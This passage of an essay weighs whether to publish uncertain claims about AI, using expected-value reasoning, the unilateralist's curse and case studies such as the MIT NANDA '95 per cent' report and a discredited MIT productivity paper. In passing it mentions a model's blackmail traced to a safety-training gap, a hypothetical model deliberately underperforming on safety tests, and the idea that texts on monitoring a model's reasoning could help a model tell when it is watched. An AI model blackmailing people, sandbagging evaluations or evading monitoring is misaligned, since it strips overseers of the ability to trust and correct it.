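A single author could achieve very little by writing fewer warnings about AI. Tice and colleagues added 5.5 billion tokens about misbehaving AI to their training data, which is roughly 4 billion words, or 400,000 essays of 10,000 words each. A famous scenario counts for more than one essay because other people quote and discuss it. Nobody knows whether a large model would need proportionally more text to be affected. Even so, all that text had a small and inconsistent effect, which is a poor reason to withhold a warning that people might need.

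Developers could instead filter out alarming text. This helped in the experiment, but the filtered model still picked the harmful action far more often than the model trained with extra good examples. With those examples added, the score after post-training was 7 per cent with filtering and 9 per cent without, so filtering contributed little. Filtering also removes knowledge that a model may need to recognise bad conduct. Tice and colleagues see a better case for filtering particular material, such as detailed descriptions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which might help a model work out when they are watching.

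Authors could make filtering easier by putting a standard identifying string in their texts, as the makers of some AI tests already do. This only works if developers look for the string, and quotations and news reports usually leave it out. A label in ordinary words may be even less useful. Baines and colleagues cite research from 2026 finding that models can fail to learn the negations in their training documents, so a label such as "this is not a prediction" might not change what a model learns from the rest of a scenario.

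Producing more writing about well-behaved AI looks like the most promising approach, although the evidence on fiction is mixed. Anthropic's stories helped but the rewritten novels did not, perhaps because Anthropic's models were more capable or because its stories explained the characters' reasons. Human authors don't have to write such stories, since AI models can produce millions of them. But the models may still need human warnings to work from. Tice and colleagues took their test situations from writing about AI risk, and someone has to think of a temptation before a document can show an AI resisting it.

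Authors can also reply that the duty falls on developers, who decide what to train on. Anthropic's own account supports this. It attributes the blackmail largely to a gap in the company's safety training, and the remedies it describes did not require anyone else to write differently. Developers also control the later stages of training, where a small amount of text or a few examples can have a large effect. A novelist cannot know which companies will copy a book or what they will train their models on afterwards.

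The reply is weaker when developers train on public collections of text and do little safety training of their own. An author who knows this can foresee some risk. But these developers' models will also learn from decades of fiction about dangerous machines, which no author can withdraw.

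## Deciding whether to publish an uncertain claim about AI

Someone with an uncertain claim about AI can publish it, keep quiet, or first try to find out whether it is true. Keeping quiet can also cause harm, because people make bad decisions when they underestimate what AI can do. A government may put off writing safety rules, for example, and a student may spend years training for work that a machine will soon do.

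### The cost of underestimating AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* provides good evidence that experts can underestimate AI. The Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, economists and other experts, as well as "superforecasters", who have unusually good records of predicting events. In late 2025 it asked what share of a set of very hard programming problems the best AI system would solve. The median expert predicted 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent. The Institute concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress, as experts and superforecasters had on three earlier tests.

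A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. The four best earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, only two more than that total. With 15 problems, the difference between 14 and 33 per cent is about three problems.

Forecasters don't always err in the same direction. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, people who made predictions for 2025 were about right on AI's test scores, underestimated AI companies' revenue, and overestimated how much the public would care about AI.

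The public expects slower AI progress than experts do. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked when AI would succeed four times out of five at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. If the superforecasters are right, someone who plans by the public's estimate will expect this ability nine years too late.

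Christine Lagarde, speaking as president of the European Central Bank, said in *The transformative power of AI* (2025) that the risks of underestimating AI were "simply too great to be ignored". She argued that Europe was still suffering from its slowness to profit from the internet, since the technology sector explains about two thirds of the productivity gap that has opened between the European Union and the United States since 2000. This shows how much a late start can harm an economy, but not that mistaken beliefs caused the delay. Lagarde also blamed a shortage of venture capital for holding back European AI.

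### The report that 95 per cent of companies gained nothing

In August 2025, many people heard that AI was failing in business. The claim came from MIT NANDA, a project connected with MIT's Media Lab that develops standards for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision). Its report *The GenAI Divide* (2025) stated that companies had invested $30 billion to $40 billion in generative AI and that 95 per cent of organisations were "getting zero return". The claim spread after Estrada (2025), in the *Fortune* article *MIT report*, wrote that 95 per cent of companies' AI pilots, or trial projects, were failing.

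The researchers' much narrower finding was that 60 per cent of organisations had evaluated AI tools built for a particular task, 20 per cent had reached the pilot stage and 5 per cent had put a tool into regular use. Four fifths of the organisations had therefore never run a pilot, so they could not be counted as having failed at one. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, calculated that a quarter of those that piloted a tool had succeeded. His figure assumes that all three percentages are shares of all the organisations. The researchers' wording mostly supports this, but they also described the 5 per cent as a share of pilots.

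"The GenAI Divide" counted a tool as a success only if users or executives said it had a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profits. A tool that saved a little time would have counted as a failure, although its return was not zero. The report also left out general tools such as ChatGPT, which nearly 40 per cent of organisations had deployed, on the grounds that these mainly helped individuals and did not raise profits. Yet staff at more than 90 per cent of the companies surveyed regularly used their own AI tools for work.

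The evidence came from 52 interviews, 153 survey responses and a review of 300 public AI projects. *Fortune* reported 150 interviews and 350 employees, and Wiblin says the magazine never corrected those numbers. If the 5 per cent came from the interviews, as he thinks, it represents two or three organisations. For three out of 52, the standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 1 to 16 per cent, and even that assumes a random sample. In *How 95% escaped into the world* (2026), the technology writer Azeem Azhar objects that the sample was not representative, and asks how the researchers chose their 300 projects.

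Readers who wanted to check the 95 per cent figure in MIT NANDA's report had to request the report through an online form. Raynovich (2025), in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*, quotes Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton business school, who read the report several times and still could not tell where the figure came from. Werbach wanted MIT NANDA to release its data or retract the report.

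All four of its authors worked on AI agents, so they also had an interest in the answer. They concluded that existing tools failed because they did not learn or remember, recommended agents that did, and named NANDA's own standards as part of the solution. They may have sincerely believed this, and Kahn (2025), in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, saw no sign that they had skewed their results. But the case shows that a seller can gain from understating what AI does now as well as from exaggerating what it will do next.

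Kahn, *Fortune*'s AI editor, reported that shares in Nvidia, Microsoft and other AI-linked companies fell significantly that week. He also mentioned another possible cause, Sam Altman's statement that there was a bubble in private AI start-ups. The Stack's *What CIOs can learn from MIT's AI report beyond the doomsday overhype* adds a third, reports that Meta had frozen AI hiring. In 2023 the consulting firm Capgemini had found that 88 per cent of AI pilots never reached regular use, and the stock market had not reacted. Kahn thought investors in August 2025 were looking for a reason to sell, in which case they might soon have found another one.

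Even Kahn's careful article changed the finding. He described the "learning gap" behind the failures as people not knowing how to use the tools, but the researchers had mainly meant that the tools themselves did not learn.

Azhar says he has heard executives cite the 95 per cent figure when deciding how to use AI, and investors cite it when judging risk. Nobody has counted the useful projects that companies dropped because of it. Some managers may have saved money by postponing an expensive system, because large gains were uncommon. A year later, McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) still reported that most organisations had yet to see significant results. The general impression that large gains were uncommon was therefore more accurate than the figure itself.

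### Weighing the benefits and harms

One way to compare publishing with silence is to estimate the expected value of publishing:

*p*(*Bt* − *Ht*) + (1 − *p*)(*Bf* − *Hf*)

Here *p* is the probability that the claim is true. *Bt* and *Ht* are the benefit and harm that publication would add if it is true, and *Bf* and *Hf* are the benefit and harm it would add if it is false. Silence scores zero, so publishing is better when the total is positive. The fork hazard argument amounts to the claim that both brackets are negative, which would make silence better at any value of *p*.

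Suppose a researcher suspects that a popular AI model deliberately does badly on safety tests to hide what it can do. All the numbers that follow are invented, and the units are arbitrary. If the suspicion is right, publishing it would help developers repair the tests (*Bt* = 100), but would also teach some people how to evade them (*Ht* = 30). If it is wrong, other researchers would learn a little from the method (*Bf* = 5), while companies would waste money replacing good tests and officials would pay less attention to the next warning (*Hf* = 45). With a 40 per cent chance that the claim is true, the expected value is

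0.4 × (100 − 30) + 0.6 × (5 − 45) = 28 − 24 = 4.

The researcher should publish, though the case for publishing is only slightly stronger than the case against. The table shows how the result changes with the probability and with the harm a false claim would do.

| Probability that the claim is true | *Hf* = 15 | *Hf* = 45 | *Hf* = 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6 | −18 | −58 |
| 40% | 22 | 4 | −26 |
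| 60% | 38 | 26 | 6 |
| 80% | 54 | 48 | 38 |

The confidence needed to publish a claim about AI depends on how much harm the claim would do if false. Publishing breaks even when the claim has about a 13 per cent chance of being true if that harm would be small (*Hf* = 15), 36 per cent in the middle case and 56 per cent if it would be large (*Hf* = 95). A suspicion that leads people to run a cheap test can be worth publishing even if it is probably wrong, but one that might start an arms programme needs much better evidence.

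The answer also depends on what other people would do. Suppose the chance that the claim is true is only 20 per cent, so that publishing a careful version (*Hf* = 45) is worth −18. Suppose too that each of *n* other researchers has a 10 per cent chance of publishing a careless version (*Hf* = 95), worth −58, and that a careful version would take its place. The chance that at least one of them publishes is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, so the careful version is now worth

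−18 + 58 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ).

This comes to −12 with one other researcher, 2 with four and 20 with ten. But if the others would be just as careful, publishing first only brings forward something that might have happened anyway. Its value then stays negative, though it approaches zero as their number grows.

People can easily abuse this argument, which resembles Altman's case for building general AI before Google did. It also fails if the careful version doesn't replace the careless one. Readers may see both and take the careful version as support for the careless one.

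Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, and authors tend to be too confident in their own claims. The calculation is still useful when two people disagree about publishing, because they can find out whether they disagree about the evidence or about what readers will do.

### When any one person can publish

Someone in a group of sensible people may publish a harmful claim even if most of the group would have kept quiet. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. In their model, people share the same good intentions, and each can take some action alone but estimates its value with some error. If everyone acts on their own estimate, the most optimistic person decides for the group.

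The unilateralist's curse gets worse as the group grows. Suppose publishing has a true value of −18, and each researcher's estimate of that value has a random error with a standard deviation of 18. A single researcher then has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that publication would do good. With five independent researchers, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 58 per cent, and with ten it is 82 per cent. If the five voted and followed the majority, they would publish by mistake only about 3 per cent of the time.

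Physicists faced this problem in early 1939. Leo Szilard, who had fled the Nazis, asked colleagues in several countries not to publish experiments on whether uranium could sustain a chain reaction. Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris did not. In April the group published an estimate that each fission released about 3.5 neutrons. The true figure is nearer 2.5, but either would be enough in principle for a chain reaction. Within days two chemists in Hamburg wrote to the German army about the possibility of a new explosive. Other physicists were working on the same question, so Joliot-Curie's silence might have gained only a short delay.

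Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that people in this position talk to each other first, or let the group decide. Someone who can't consult the others can still ask why nobody else has published. The others may not know about the claim, or they may have judged it too weak or too dangerous to publish. Bidders at an auction have a similar reason for caution, because the winner is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

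### How this reasoning can silence warnings

The first person to notice a danger is nearly always in a minority. If that person has to wait until most colleagues agree, the warning may come too late. The colleagues may also work for the company whose product is dangerous, and so have their own reasons to prefer silence.

Giving everyone a veto creates the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic person then decides. Suppose the true value of publishing is +18 and the estimates are as unreliable as before. If all ten researchers have to approve, the chance that at least one wrongly objects is 82 per cent, the same as the chance that at least one of the ten would wrongly publish in the earlier example. A majority vote avoids both problems, but only if the errors are independent and centred on the true value.

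Experts often make the same errors because they read the same papers, and they may all be too cautious, as seems to have happened with the Forecasting Research Institute's programming question. A researcher who deferred to the median expert in late 2025 would have withheld a correct claim that AI was about to do much better. During the missile gap, too, the most accurate forecast came from a minority, the Army and Navy.

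Critics of AI hype can also silence warnings by demanding proof only from the people who give them. In *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, Thais (2024) defines hype as any claim about AI's performance or capabilities that lacks support from rigorous experiments or theory. She has good reasons for wanting such support, including that exaggeration can expose people to unreliable systems and distort research. But a warning about a system that nobody has built can't meet her standard, and neither can a reassurance that it will be safe. Applying the standard only to warnings leaves the reassurance unchallenged.

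The objection is a good reason to reject any rule that requires permission to publish, but a weaker reason not to consult anyone. Two or three knowledgeable readers with different employers can find mistakes, and the author can still publish if their criticisms are poor. The author can also limit the harm of being wrong by asking for a modest response. Asking people to run a test on their model does little harm if the fear is unfounded, whereas asking them to stop using the model may do a lot.

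### How far a discredited study travelled

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted a paper on how an AI tool had affected 1,018 scientists at an unnamed American materials company. He reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44 per cent more materials and filed 39 per cent more patents, according to The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted*. He also reported that the best scientists gained most, but that many were less satisfied with their work. The paper had not been peer reviewed.

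*An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study*, by Dugan and Lahart, describes how the student's paper gained and then lost credibility, and Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* lists some of the institutions that cited it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | Toner-Rodgers presents the paper to leading economists, and a witness cites it in testimony to Congress |
| December 2024 | The *Wall Street Journal* features him and his mentors |
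| 5 January 2025 | Charles Elkan, a computer scientist, emails his doubts to two of the mentors |
| February 2025 | The mentors take the case to MIT's discipline committee |
| 27 March 2025 | The Congressional Research Service refers to the paper in a report on AI at work |
| 1 April 2025 | Lagarde cites it in her speech |
| 16 May 2025 | MIT disowns it |

Elkan became suspicious without needing the data, because the tool seemed too good for the date when the company had supposedly introduced it. He knew of only two American materials companies with so many scientists, Corning and 3M, and wondered why either would keep such a success quiet. Both companies later told the *Wall Street Journal* that they had not run the experiment or shared data with Toner-Rodgers.

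The drafts also contained warning signs. In April 2024 Toner-Rodgers wrote that the scientists worked in 421 teams, but by September the number was 221. The reported share of ideas that came from AI had also fallen, from more than three quarters to 57 per cent.

MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) states that the university has no confidence in the data or in the truth of the research. Privacy law prevents MIT from publishing the findings of its inquiry. Toner-Rodgers told other students that the data were real but that, after the company tried to pull out, he had faked an agreement to use them.

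The mentors, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, said they were speaking publicly because the paper was affecting discussions and forecasts about AI and science. It is harder to find a decision that the paper changed. In a speech warning against underestimating AI, Lagarde used it as one of three studies to support her point that AI may help strong performers most. Without it, she would still have had the other two and would probably have given the same speech. MIT disowned the paper six weeks later, but in July 2026 the bank's online copy of the speech still cited it with no correction.

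### Stating probabilities and limits

Authors can tell readers how sure they are, and a number is clearer than a word such as "possible". If MIT NANDA had written that two or three organisations out of 52 had succeeded, few people would have mistaken its finding for a measurement of the whole economy. The experts' forecast of 14 per cent was useful partly because anyone could see that it was wrong.

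Experiments suggest that precise caveats do little to reduce readers' trust. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), van der Bles and colleagues gave thousands of people facts such as unemployment figures, with or without a statement of uncertainty. A numerical range reduced trust only slightly, while a vague verbal warning reduced it more. In *Scientific Uncertainty in News Coverage of Cancer Research* (2008), Jensen found that readers trusted scientists more when news stories reported the limitations the scientists acknowledged in their own work.

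Jensen's result is encouraging for honest authors, but it also means a caveat may make a speculative claim more persuasive. Neither experiment measured whether people acted differently afterwards. A label saying that a text is only a scenario may affect behaviour as little as the one on the Citrini memo did.

Summaries of the work also need to keep its caveats. Good Judgment complains in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the Forecasting Research Institute's own blog post left out important qualifications that were in its full report on when AI would beat human forecasters. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a reason to want those qualifications noticed.

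Sumner and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases about health research from British universities with the journal articles and news stories on the same studies. When a press release gave readers stronger advice than the article did, 58 per cent of the news stories also exaggerated the advice, compared with 17 per cent when it did not. This doesn't prove that the press releases caused the difference. Exaggerated press releases did not clearly get more coverage, so an author probably loses little by putting the main limitation in the title or first sentence.

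### Checking a claim before publication

A reliable check before publication can be worth more than any caveat. In the invented example, the claim had a 40 per cent chance of being true, and publishing immediately had an expected value of 4. If a perfect test could settle the matter first, the researcher would publish only if the claim was true, and the expected value would rise to 0.4 × 70 = 28. Even if the delay cut the benefit of a true warning from 100 to 70, the expected value of waiting would be 0.4 × (70 − 30) = 16. Real tests make mistakes, and some dangers are too urgent to wait for a test, but the gain is large enough to justify considerable effort on testing.

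Whoever checks a claim needs access to the evidence. Thais points out that exaggerated claims shift the work of checking to customers, regulators and outside researchers, who may not have the system or the data. Outsiders with access can achieve a lot. For example, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial face-analysis software and found racial and gender bias, which put pressure on the companies to improve it. MIT NANDA could have given its interview records, with names removed, to an independent statistician before announcing a percentage. Economists at MIT have since discussed examining students' raw data.

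Telling the affected parties before publishing can give them a chance to check the claim and fix the problem. Security researchers often tell a company about a flaw in its software and set a deadline, commonly 90 days, after which they publish. The same approach suits a claim that a particular AI model is dangerous, because its developer can test the model at once. The deadline matters because the developer may prefer not to reply. Private notice is less suitable for a claim that could move share prices, since the people who receive it could trade on it before everyone else knows.

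Elkan wrote privately to the mentors, which was fair to a student who might have been innocent. But more than four months passed between his email and MIT's statement, and in that time both Lagarde and the Congressional Research Service relied on the paper. MIT could have announced earlier that it was reviewing the data. That would have warned readers, but it would have damaged Toner-Rodgers's reputation if the doubts had proved mistaken.

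### Correcting a claim afterwards

Authors can correct some errors quickly. Before the Forecasting Research Institute introduced its expert panel, it asked what share of the panel would later choose each of several scenarios as the best description of AI progress. Readers pointed out that this differs from asking how likely each scenario is, and the Institute revised its report and online post, according to the comments on *Introducing LEAP*. It could do so easily because it had published its question wording and accepted that the critics were right.

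A correction works less well once people have acted. On 8 September 2008 an old article about United Airlines' 2002 bankruptcy reappeared online, and investors mistook it for news. The parent company's shares fell by as much as 76 per cent within minutes, until the exchange halted trading in them. Carvalho, Klagge and Moench (*The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock*, 2011) found that the shares recovered most of the loss once investors learned of the mistake, but ended the day 11 per cent down and took about six trading days to return to the range expected without the false story. Anyone who sold near the bottom did not get the money back, even though the story was easier to refute than most claims about AI.

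People may also accept a correction without changing what they want to do. Nyhan and colleagues (2020) found that fact-checks of Donald Trump's claims made Americans' beliefs more accurate, even among his supporters, but hardly affected their opinion of him. Nyhan and Reifler (2015) told people that the flu vaccine cannot give them flu. Fewer then believed the myth, but those most worried about side effects became less willing to have the vaccine. A manager who learns that the 95 per cent figure is unreliable might likewise remain opposed to AI, because the figure was never the main reason.

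A correction seems to work better when it replaces the false explanation with a true one. Johnson and Seifert (1994) gave people reports that first attributed a warehouse fire to paint and gas cylinders in a cupboard, then corrected this by saying the cupboard had been empty. Many readers still used the paint to explain the smoke, but they did so less when the correction also gave evidence of arson. Someone correcting the 95 per cent figure would therefore do better to explain that most of the organisations never ran a pilot than to say only that the figure is wrong.

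The correction also has to reach the people who relied on the claim. MIT asked Toner-Rodgers to withdraw his paper from the website where he had posted it, but he had not done so by 16 May. The site accepted withdrawal requests only from authors, so MIT asked it to mark the paper as withdrawn. Someone still had to tell those who had cited the paper, starting with the European Central Bank.
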